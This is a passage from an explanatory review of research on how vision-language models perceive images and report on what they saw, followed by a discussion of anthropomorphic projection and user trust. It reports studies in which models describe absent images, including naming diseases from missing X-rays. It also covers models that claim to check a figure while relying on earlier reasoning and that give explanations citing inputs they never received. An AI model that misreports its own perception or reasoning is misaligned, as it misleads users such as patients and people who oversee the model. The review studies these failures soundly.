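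The models wrote remarks similar to the added sentence in 87–97% of their responses, though the Instruct versions did so because a system prompt asked them to. When the researchers swapped the picture at a remark that Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking had written itself, where there was one, accuracy was 35.3%, about the same as before.

A model that answers wrongly may have registered the new picture but followed its earlier reasoning anyway. Pictures don't normally change halfway through a problem, so relying on earlier reasoning is usually sensible. But a model that does this is not checking the figure, even if it writes that it is.

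Shi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. For each token the model wrote, they added up the attention to image tokens and averaged the total over the attention heads in a layer. In layer 55 of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the average rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own remark and from 0.65 to 2.85 after the user's instruction. They conclude that the remark doesn't raise attention to the image enough.

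More than half of the difference between these two increases comes from the lower starting point before the user's instruction. The levels afterwards, 2.41 and 2.85, are fairly close, and in layer 57 they are nearly equal, at 1.20 and 1.21. Such a small gap seems unlikely to explain the difference between 34.1% and 85.4% accuracy on its own. The weight the model gives to its own earlier text probably matters too.

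Doubling the attention to image tokens throughout Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking raised its post-swap accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, so attention is part of the cause. However, the model still did worse than it did with a user's instruction.

### "I see ..."

Models sometimes describe images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model gets details of a real input wrong. They wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without any image to models including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

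The descriptions could be very specific, down to the number on a car's licence plate. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. The model often answered "normal" or declined to diagnose, but it named a disease more often than it gave those two responses combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

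A correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the picture either. When the researchers removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their usual scores on average. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro without images, or 47.9%, compared with 76.0% with them. Its "mirage score", which is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, is 63%.

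That ratio includes lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting 25 points from both figures leaves GPT-5.1 with 22.9 points without images and 51 with them. It therefore kept 45% of its score, which is still a lot for a test of visual understanding. Asadi and colleagues stress that, in every case, models scored more without images than they gained from them. After the correction for guessing, this no longer holds for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, where it gained 28.1 points from the images, slightly more than the 22.9 it scored above chance without them.

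Some of the clues are in the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that could not process images on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written for the benchmark.

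Removing the questions that models can answer without images may cause a benchmark to understate how well models see. Asadi and colleagues dropped every question in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the remaining 240 questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter presumably keeps many questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, which would lower the score.

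### Why guessing lowered the score

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when it hadn't been told, even though the questions were the same and the image was missing both times. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five and the same in two.

Their explanation is that when the model is told to guess, it considers clues it can state, such as which diagnosis is most common. When it behaves as if there were an image, it also uses hidden patterns in how benchmark questions are written, then describes an image that would justify the answer. Consistent with this, merely naming the benchmark raised models' accuracy.

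The researchers acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism from behaviour. A simpler possibility, which requires neither two modes nor an imagined picture, is that the extra instruction makes the question look less like those in the training data, so the model relies less on patterns it learned there. Adding an irrelevant instruction of similar length and testing more than one model would help decide between the explanations.

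### When there is a picture

Vision-language models can describe a missing picture, and they might also ignore one they are given. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, whether photographs contained particular objects. They then replaced each object with an unrelated one. Six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases. The models' accuracy was near chance without an image, so they did use the pictures. They may have relied on the rest of the scene, as when a baseball field suggests a baseball glove.

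The models' answers also did not show changes in how strongly they favoured "yes". When the researchers blacked out the object, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" fell but often stayed positive, so the answer was still "yes". Given "unknown" as a third option, Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of pictures that were mostly noise, but never when there was no picture.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to tell from a model's activations whether it had used a picture. They called a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the picture, and compared these responses with ones where the model said it could not answer without a picture. To keep a question's wording from revealing the classification, they paired slightly different versions of the same question that had led to different outcomes.

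On these pairs, simple probes of the residual stream and attention outputs in two open-weight models were right 57–81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depended on the model, benchmark and place probed. A classifier given only the text of the responses was right 45–67% of the time. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about mirages that the wording does not, but not enough to judge a single answer reliably.

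Another kind of probe reached 97% on one benchmark by using the difference between the activations with and without the picture. Some of this success is built into the method, because the researchers defined a mirage by how similar the responses with and without the picture were, and they usually averaged the activations over the words of those responses. Two responses with nearly the same words would probably have similar activations, whatever produced them.

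Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage. In a "textual bias" mirage, the model gets the answer from the question and ignores the picture. In a "spurious image" mirage, it represents something visual that isn't there. Their main evidence is that probes worked best on radiology questions, nearly all of which seem to require the picture. But the probes did not improve when the researchers sorted questions in the other benchmarks by whether they seem to require a picture.

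When a vision-language model outputs "I see a nodule" for an image that contains none, the report is wrong about the image but may still describe the model's internal state correctly, if the model represents a nodule there. If the model has only inferred that "nodule" is the likely answer, the report is wrong about its internal state too.

Developers can make mirages less common. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% in 14 models. They then checked whether the picture matched the question and withheld answers when it did not, which reduced the rate to 7.5%. The check used a separate image encoder instead of the model's own report.

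*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained the models themselves to refuse to answer when an image was unsuitable. Mirage rates on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer described blank images, but some still answered from the wrong image when it was of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. They also sometimes refused to answer when given the correct image.

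### "I used the image"

A model given a picture and text may report which of them it needed. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) compares such reports with what happened when an input was removed or restored. The paper uses four tasks. One was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. Two presented the same mathematical problem as text and as an image. The fourth asked questions about a driving scene, with the car's six camera views divided into two sets.

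The researchers first gave each of ten models only one of the two inputs. The model had to answer, predict its answer with both inputs, and say whether the one it had was sufficient. They then supplied the missing input. The table gives medians across models and missing inputs.

| Task | Predicted a changed answer | Answer changed | Said the input was insufficient | Changed answers flagged as insufficient |
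|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Parity of a function | 0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Maximum flow in a network | 0% | 34.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 58.6% |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, answers changed more often than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. The ten models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

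The first two columns may understate how good the models are at this. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to still calling a film "drama, romance" after seeing the poster, and 7% to each of ten other answers. Its best single prediction is "drama, romance", even though it assigns a 70% probability to changing its answer. A low rate of predicted changes is therefore compatible with good self-knowledge.

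The statements about sufficiency don't have this problem, but they were also unreliable for films. Models seldom said that the plot or the poster alone was insufficient, and when they did, their answer changed 77.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70.1% for all films. The statements were more reliable for driving scenes, where in the median case every statement of insufficiency preceded a changed answer, but there were only 55 questions.

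The wording of the prompt also affected the predictions. The original prompt said that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised their predicted rate of change for films from 10.3% to 32.0%, still far below the actual rate. The 70.1% is also partly due to strict scoring, which counted adding or dropping a single genre as a change. With a looser rule, the median was 62.9%.

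Models also misjudged how inputs they had already seen affected their answers. When given both a film's plot and its poster, they implied for 48.8% of films that the plot alone would have led to the same answer but the poster alone would not. This was true for 25.5% of films. They said that neither input alone would have been enough for 14.3% of films, but the true figure was 38.0%.

For driving scenes, the researchers also knew which cameras showed the relevant evidence. When a model credited one set of cameras, that set contained the evidence 97.3% of the time. When the test of removing inputs singled out one set, that set contained the evidence only 86.9% of the time. Models thus seem better at identifying where the evidence is than what their answers depended on. Locating the evidence doesn't require privileged access, since an outsider could do it by looking at the pictures.

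### Rules that models state and then break

Models can also misdescribe how they use what they see. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked five models and 173 people how much of an object must be a certain colour for it to count as that colour. They also showed both groups partly coloured line drawings and asked what colour the object was.

GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a familiar colour. In one case, it set a threshold of 50% and noted that an apple was "predominantly white", but called it red. When a drawing contained no colour, four of the models, including GPT-5, still named one in 15–25% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and the human participants never did.

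GPT-5-mini's estimates of how much of each drawing was coloured were close to correct, so misjudging the area can't be why it broke its rule. Its knowledge of the object seems to have overridden the rule. After allowing for how dense the drawings were, GPT-5 followed its rule 25 percentage points less often for objects in their familiar colour than for plain shapes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 5 points.

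Nemitz and colleagues read their results generously when they say that people followed their rules. People who stated a rule first said on average that 60% of an object had to be coloured, yet they began to name the colour at about 33%. The researchers attribute the gap to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas. But the earlier work they cite found overestimates of 10–20%, too little to make 33% look like 60%, and they did not ask the participants to estimate the areas. Unlike the models' judgements, people's were at least consistent across apples and pentagons.

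### "I see it" and "I am thinking of it"

Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the ability to tell what one perceived from what one's own mind produced. People use this ability, for example, to work out whether they locked the door or only thought about it. A vision-language model faces a similar problem when it receives a picture of a dog while the concept "pizza" is active for some other reason.

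In November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested Gemma-3-27B with concept injection, asking it both what it saw and what thought, if any, an experimenter had injected. When they showed it a plain grey image and injected a concept while it was answering, it identified the concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one. When they used the same injection but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept 3.3% of the time, so the question about thoughts affected how often it named the concept.

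When the image showed an object, correct identifications of the injected concept fell from 35% to 3%, although the model usually named the visible object correctly. When the researchers doubled the injection strength with the grey image, the model mistakenly claimed to see the injected concept in 51% of trials, up from 23%.

Where the researchers added the concept also affected what the model said:

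| Added while Gemma processed a grey image | Claimed to see the concept | Reported an injected thought |
|---|---|---|
| Concept, inside the vision encoder | 43% | 0% |
| Concept, at the image tokens | 47% | 0% |
| Random direction, at the image tokens | 0% | 46% |
| Concept, while answering | 23% | 45% |

It is debatable whether the second row shows a failure of reality monitoring. The later layers get information about the picture only from the image tokens. If someone alters those tokens to represent a pizza, "I see a pizza" describes what reached those layers, even though there is no pizza in the picture. Someone who sees a flash when a surgeon stimulates their visual cortex makes a similar mistake. The results with random directions show that Gemma can report a disturbance at the image tokens, but it seems to do so when the disturbance doesn't resemble anything it could have seen.

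The same mistake appeared in ordinary captions. When the researchers injected absent objects at the image tokens for 108 real photographs, 87% of the captions mentioned them. One caption for a photograph of a zebra mentioned pizzas. But when asked directly whether the injected object was present, Gemma said "yes" for only 12–19% of the photographs, compared with 7% without an injection. The 87% figure shows that altered activations can easily enter a description, but it doesn't measure how often this happens without an experimenter's intervention.

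Even Gemma's successes depended on the wording of the prompt. The usual prompt explained that injected thoughts were separate from the image. Removing that explanation reduced correct identifications to 10%, and asking about the injection before the picture reduced them to zero. With another wording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures when nothing had been injected. These "thoughts" were associations with the visible object, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

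None of the five other models reliably identified injected concepts. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injections but named the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than when it gave the first word that came to mind. When nothing was injected, InternVL3.5-8B still reported an injection for 150 of 151 pictures. Only one of the six models succeeded, so a model that can describe pictures does not automatically have reality monitoring.

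### Detail that never reaches the answer

The opposite failure is that a model has visual information but doesn't use it in its answer. *VLMs Need Words* gives an example, a task in which the model matches a marked point in one picture to one of four options in another. Some points have ordinary names, such as a bicycle's pedal, but others don't, such as the place where two tubes of the frame meet.

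The researchers compared the models' written answers with a direct reading of their activations, which picked the option whose internal representation was most similar to that of the marked point. They ran similar tests with shapes and faces. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would give 25%:

| What the model had to match | Best written answers | Reading of activations |
|---|---|---|
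| Named points on objects | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Unnamed points on objects | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Common shapes, such as stars | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random squiggles | 57.1% | 86.1% |
| Celebrities' faces | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown faces | 65.7% | 74.1% |

The gap was larger for things without a name, though only slightly for faces. The reading had some advantages over the model, since the researchers specified exactly where to look and reported whichever layer worked best. But it had the same advantages for named things, so they do not easily explain why the gap was so much larger for squiggles than for stars.

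Names seem to let the model match shapes without comparing them. If it recognises both shapes as stars, it can match the words instead. With squiggles, it uses made-up descriptions in the same way, which can make it less accurate. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 57.1% of squiggles when it answered immediately, but only 37.7% when it reasoned in words first. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, called verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face can make it harder to recognise later.

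To test the role of names, the researchers taught the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B a name for each squiggle. They trained it on single pictures so that it did not practise matching. Its matching accuracy rose from 29% to 86% with ordinary nouns such as "anchor", and to 63% with random strings of letters and digits. Gemma-3-4B also improved with every kind of name, but most with random strings.

Models can also learn to match shapes without naming them. After training on 1,000 examples of matching squiggles, both small models matched about 99% of new squiggles of the same complexity. They also did well on small mazes, which they had never seen in training. The models' design therefore allows them to compare shapes directly, but their usual training seems to do little to encourage it.

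### Perception, access and reporting

Omissions and errors in a model's answer can arise at different points. In a failure of perception, the information in the activations is missing or wrong before the model starts to answer. In the zebra photograph, the altered image tokens already represented pizzas, so even a model that described its input perfectly would have mentioned them.

In a failure of access, correct information is present but doesn't reach the process that produces the answer. With the squiggles, for example, the activations contained enough detail to match most of them, but the written answers were often wrong. A better image encoder might not help much in such a case, because the model needs to make better use of what the encoder already supplies.

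A failure of reporting occurs when a model could give the right answer but something about the question or its training prevents it. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked Gemma about an injected concept before asking about the picture, it never reported an injection. They then added a direction that made it more inclined to say "yes", and it correctly identified the concept in 39% of trials. That direction doesn't contain the concept's name, so the information must already have been available to the model. With a different prompt, the same direction produced more "yes" answers but hardly any correct names, because the model still treated the concept as something it saw.

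The researchers place these stages at different depths of Gemma's 62 layers. They replaced a real photograph's image tokens with those of a grey image, starting at different layers, to find out when the picture interferes with reports of injected thoughts. Starting at layer 15 restored correct reports, but starting at layer 25 did not, so the interfering information must leave the image tokens between those layers. Gemma identified injected thoughts best at layer 37, and the direction that restored its reports acted at layer 45. This order is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and a few selected layers, and the experiments do not show that each stage has its own mechanism.

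### What is known about closed models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from open-weight models. This includes the evidence from VisualSwap, the replaced objects, the mirage probes, the injection experiments and the matching tests. Some of these tests require access to a model's activations. Shi and colleagues left out closed models because these do not support the procedure VisualSwap requires.

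Tests that use only questions and answers have included closed models, but not GPT-6 Astra. The mirage study included models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the colour study included Claude Opus 4.6. The most recent closed models tested are GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in Javadov and colleagues' study of claims about which input a model needed. They ran both models without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to how people use them for difficult problems.

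Anyone can still check a closed model by asking it the same question with and without the picture. If the description hardly changes, the picture probably contributed little to it. If the description does change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have used the picture or may have produced a different mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues left such cases out of their probes for this reason.

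## Anthropomorphic projection, the opposite error, and their costs

Anthropomorphic projection means assuming that an AI system perceives, finds things hard or fails as a person would. For example, a vision-language model can write "I see a fracture" without being given an image. A reader may still assume that it looked at an X-ray, because a person who says this almost always has.

Anthropomorphic projection is a mistake because it lacks evidence, even if its conclusion is true. Someone who assumes that a recent model recognises a cat by its outline may well be right, but they are projecting if their only reason is that they recognise cats that way themselves. They are no longer projecting once they have changed the cat's texture in an image and checked whether the model still recognises it.

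*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) describes a case in which the assumption fails. The network VGG-16 can choose from more than 100 dog breeds but has no general "dog" category. When it receives a picture of an unfamiliar dog, it may answer "Chesapeake Bay retriever". A person who gave that answer would probably know a lot about dogs, but the network has no more general label to give.

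Describing a system in human words does not always mean projecting human traits onto it. A chess player may say that a program "wants" to protect its queen because this predicts the next move, without believing that the program has desires. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) accept such words as shorthand if it is clear how much they are meant to imply. An engineer who avoids human words and says only "the classifier" is still projecting if they test it only on pictures that people find difficult.

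Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, make the same distinction between words and assumptions. They used a language model to identify abstracts with at least one sentence in which "he" or "she" would fit a system better than "it". Among papers about large language models, the share of such abstracts rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. This measures how researchers write, and some may write this way without assuming that the systems are humanlike.

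Someone can be sure that a model isn't conscious and still assume that it perceives as people do, for example by expecting it to have as much trouble with fog as they would. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. People who credited it with more feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study did not establish cause and effect, but it suggests that persuading people that a model isn't conscious may do little to correct their trust in its answers.

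### Why people project

Freire and colleagues review several explanations for anthropomorphism. People know their own minds better than any other, and a social species benefits from guessing what others intend. The psychologist Justin Barrett adds that mistaking a bush for a predator is less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush, so people may have evolved to see agents too readily. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described a story of pursuit and escape.

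These theories explain why people see intentions in machines. They are less helpful in explaining why anyone would expect a machine to struggle with the same sums as a schoolchild. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest a simpler reason, which is that most users don't know what an AI system finds hard and fall back on what they know about people. In their model, the difficulty that a user expects a task to have for the system is

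*λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for the system)

where *λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If 80% of people fail a task and the system fails it 20% of the time, a user with *λ* = 0.5 expects a difficulty of 50%.

On this account, projection is a sensible first guess that causes problems when people keep it for too long. Developers also encourage projection by giving their systems names and a conversational manner. This is consistent with Bonezzi and colleagues' finding that people project less onto an algorithm than onto another person.

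### Easy mistakes and hard successes

To test their model, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. On average, people answered 67% correctly and ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. ChatGPT got about one problem in five wrong, whether people found it easy or hard.

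The researchers then asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would answer problems correctly. People expected it to get around 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Learning that ChatGPT had failed a problem lowered their expectations more when the problem was easy for people, and learning that it had succeeded raised them more when the problem was hard for people.

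An invented example shows how this goes wrong. A user believes that an assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects these success rates:

| | Problems easy for people | Problems hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assistant | 95% | 70% |
| Weak assistant | 70% | 20% |

A user thinks an assistant is equally likely to be strong, with a 70% chance of solving a hard problem, or weak, with a 20% chance. The user therefore gives it a 45% chance on a hard problem. The assistant then fails an easy problem, which a strong assistant would do 5% of the time and a weak one 30%. The probability that it is strong drops from 1/2 to 5/(5 + 30), or 1/7, and its estimated chance on a hard problem drops to 1/7 × 70% + 6/7 × 20%, or about 27%. If it had failed a hard problem instead, the estimate would have dropped to about 34%.

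Now suppose that the assistant's success rate doesn't depend on how hard people find a problem, as with ChatGPT on these problems, and that a strong assistant solves 90% of all problems and a weak one 70%. The correct estimate for a hard problem is then 80% before the failure and 75% after it, whether the assistant failed an easy problem or a hard one. The user did the arithmetic correctly but used a table of success rates that describes people.

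In the experiment, the fitted slopes imply that a failure on an easy task lowered people's expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard task raised them by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that AI performance is generally unrelated to human difficulty. Where the two are related, the same habit would improve people's predictions.

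Practice helps, but it doesn't help everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux asked 117 participants to assign problems from two sets to either a person or ChatGPT. People had solved 78% of the first set and 23% of the second, while ChatGPT had solved 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, learning each time whether their choice had succeeded, and then made a final decision about ten more problems from each set. The best plan was to use people for the first set and ChatGPT for the second, which would give 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for using ChatGPT throughout.

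Half the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and seemed to type its answers. The others dealt with a "black box". In the first group, 34% gave all the work to the AI and 55% chose the best plan. In the second, the figures were 15% and 73%. The researchers' theory predicts that people who project will never settle on dividing the work, but most people in both groups did. The feedback seems to have overcome projection in many of them. The two presentations differed in several ways, so it's unclear which difference mattered.

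### Mistakes no person would make

The same researchers also studied Dewey, a chatbot for parents that matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. When it picks the wrong answer, the parent gets good advice about something else. Asked for the best brand of car seat, Dewey once gave advice on where to install the seat and another time on baby food. Parents rated the two answers as equally useless but thought the baby food answer was a much less reasonable misunderstanding.

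In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw three good answers from the chatbot Dewey and then two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that were reasonable misunderstandings, and half saw strange ones. The strange answers reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about six of the parents who had seen strange answers (1.3%) and 15 of the others (3.3%) went on to use the chatbot, so the evidence about actual use is weak.

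Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in quality can't explain the difference in trust. But the parents did not know how Dewey found its answers, and a bizarre mistake by an unfamiliar system is some reason for caution. Bizarre mistakes are less likely to mislead, though, because a parent will notice at once that an answer about baby food is wrong but might act on a plausible error.

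In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a language model's right and wrong answers. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people misjudged where the models would succeed.

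A more recent experiment found much less effect on use. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error in ten and 21 cents after seeing five in ten. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI a little more.

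Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept strange failures if the pattern is clear. Their participants saw the diagrams in rough order of difficulty, which made the pattern easy to spot. People similarly know what calculators can do, even though calculators are very unlike people.

### Judging what a detector missed

Some inspectors have to judge an AI system's perception directly. Müller (2025) imitated a safety audit in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*. In each of three experiments, 33 members of the public watched short image sequences of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100.

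In the first experiment, participants rated the AI 95 when its detection was flawless, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. This looks like projection, since people were more forgiving of misses they might have made themselves. But they were not very forgiving, since missing even a barely visible person lowered the rating by about 25 points. Participants also mentioned their own ability to see the person in only about 4% of their written explanations.

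The ratings depended more on where the missed person was:

| Missed person's position | Hard to see | In plain sight |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, within 40 metres | 36 | 45 |
| In the train's path, farther away | 57–62 | 46 |
| Outside the path, within 40 metres | 69 | 64 |
| Outside the path, farther away | 77–82 | 67 |

When the person was close to the train, participants judged obvious misses only slightly more harshly than other misses, or even less harshly, although the scenes also differed in other ways. Müller points out that people who are hard to see are often far away, where the train could still brake, so participants may have been lenient about those misses partly because they seemed less dangerous. The obvious misses also often involved a person whom the AI had detected and then lost, which looks odd whatever one believes about machine vision.

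The instructions had said that the AI could only detect people and could not judge danger. Participants may still have expected it, like a human lookout, to notice above all the person on the tracks. They may also have been rating how well the system would prevent collisions, which is a reasonable concern but differs from how well it detects people. An auditor who confuses the two could blame the detector for a fault elsewhere in the system, or overlook poor detection because nobody in the test scenes was in danger. Müller's participants were not auditors, so this risk is an inference.

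### When the system explains its answer

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a system's explanations help people notice that it sees less than they do. The researchers secretly removed the colour from some pictures before giving them to systems that answer questions about images. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour. Half of them saw only the system's answer, and half also saw its explanation. All the greyscale examples used questions that the system had answered correctly with the colour picture and incorrectly with the greyscale one.

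The explanations often mentioned colours that were not in the system's input. Asked what season a photograph showed, one system answered "fall" and explained "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". The system could have guessed that the trees were green, whereas a person who says so has normally seen them.

Participants rated the systems' abilities from 1 to 5. Explanations raised the average rating for recognising colours in the greyscale examples from 1.7 to 2.2, although the systems had no colour to recognise. The explanations also raised the average ratings for overall competence from 1.7 to 2.0 and for recognising shapes from 2.2 to 2.8.

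Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations create an illusion of competence. The illusion was limited, since participants still rated the systems poorly. The higher ratings for shape may even have been more accurate, because removing colour leaves most shapes visible. If explanations had helped people find the fault, they should have widened the gap between the ratings for shape and colour. The gap grew from 0.4 to 0.8 points for artificial scenes of coloured objects but shrank from 0.4 to 0.3 for photographs. Participants also saw answers from several systems in a mixed order, so they could not notice one system repeatedly getting colours wrong, as a regular user might.

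These systems were small and are now obsolete. Current models write much more convincing explanations, which could strengthen the effect, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they do.

### Costs in medicine and driving

Studies of professionals have documented some downsides of misjudging AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight. They also cite Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. Neither result shows that projection was the cause. A radiologist might discount an AI's prediction out of professional pride, or because they can't tell how much of it repeats what they already know.

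A driver supervising an automated car might see a cyclist clearly, assume that the car has detected the cyclist too, and therefore brake too late. Each step is plausible, and the laboratory results make the driver's assumption more so, but they don't establish that this has injured anyone. Investigators would need to know what the driver believed about the car's perception at the time to connect projection with a particular accident. The same applies to a doctor who trusts an AI's fluent description of a scan.

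### The opposite error

People can also be too reluctant to credit a system with an ability. In the 1990s, the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal, in advance of any evidence, to see humanlike traits in other animals. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike, the simplest explanation is usually that similar processes produce the behavior in both. His objection to deciding in advance also applies to neural networks, but this argument doesn't, because it relies on common ancestry.

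The philosopher Cameron Buckner introduced a related term, "anthropofabulation", in 2013. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) summarises it as defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people do it. Introspection is a good example, because people also give false explanations of their own choices. A model's false explanation, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, is therefore poor evidence that it differs from people.

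Millière and Rathkopf identify two further mistakes. They call the first "auxiliary oversight", which means concluding that a system lacks an ability because it failed a task, when something else caused the failure. In one study they discuss, people seemed better than language models at following deeply nested sentences. But the people got instructions, practice and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

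The way researchers ask can also hide an ability. A model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", yet do worse when asked which sentence is better. Answering the question requires an explicit judgement about grammar as well as sensitivity to it. Limiting computation can have the same effect, since some models fail a problem when they have to answer immediately but solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.

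A defender of AI could use this argument to excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf limit it by requiring that the extra demand lowers performance and is separate from the ability in question. But it can be hard to decide what is separate. If a model loses count of 106 rings, one could say that it sees every ring but can't keep its place. That might be a fair defence of its vision if its activations turn out to represent all the rings, but its count would still be no use to someone who needs to know how many there are.

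The second mistake Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a successful method because people use a different one. Haiku's way of adding can be real addition even though schools don't teach it. Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the method works for sums the model has not seen. A system that had only memorised a long list of sums would fail this test, however human its explanations sounded.

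### How to use a human analogy

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to ban human analogies. Ibrahim and Cheng argue for moving beyond them, but grant that such analogies helped inspire useful techniques, such as having a model reason step by step. Millière and Rathkopf think research on a model's abilities has to begin with human ones, but as a "search template" and not as a requirement. Mueller cites Bos and colleagues' view that assuming humanlike thinking can be an effective first model of an AI system. Mueller also lists what psychologists know about how people classify pictures, and many of the items suggest a way to test an AI system. For instance, people can recognise a dog that is partly hidden, in an unusual pose, or visible only as a shadow.

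The case against human analogies is that they limit what researchers think of trying. Ibrahim and Cheng point to promising models that read raw bytes instead of the word-like pieces that seem natural to people, and that may cope better with spelling mistakes. Other models reason by passing activations back into the network without turning them into words. The curve Haiku uses to count characters is another method that a human analogy is unlikely to have suggested.

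Critics of using human terms for AI systems recommend describing what a system did. Freire and colleagues mention AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's proposal to say that a system's output contains the answer, instead of that the system knows it. This wording is clumsy in conversation but useful in a test report, because it prompts readers to ask where the answer came from. Ibrahim and Cheng also want tests designed around the ways models fail, since exams written for people mostly cover what people find hard.

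Researchers agree less about whether to change the systems or their users. Mueller proposes better explanations, training for users, and algorithms that classify more like people do. In an interview by Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux suggests that model training take into account that some mistakes damage trust more than others. This would probably make models more pleasant to use. But if developers removed the strange mistakes first, the remaining ones would be harder to notice, and a model could gain more trust than its accuracy justified. The results of Anthis and colleagues suggest that showing people clearly where a system fails may be enough, even if its pattern of errors differs from theirs.

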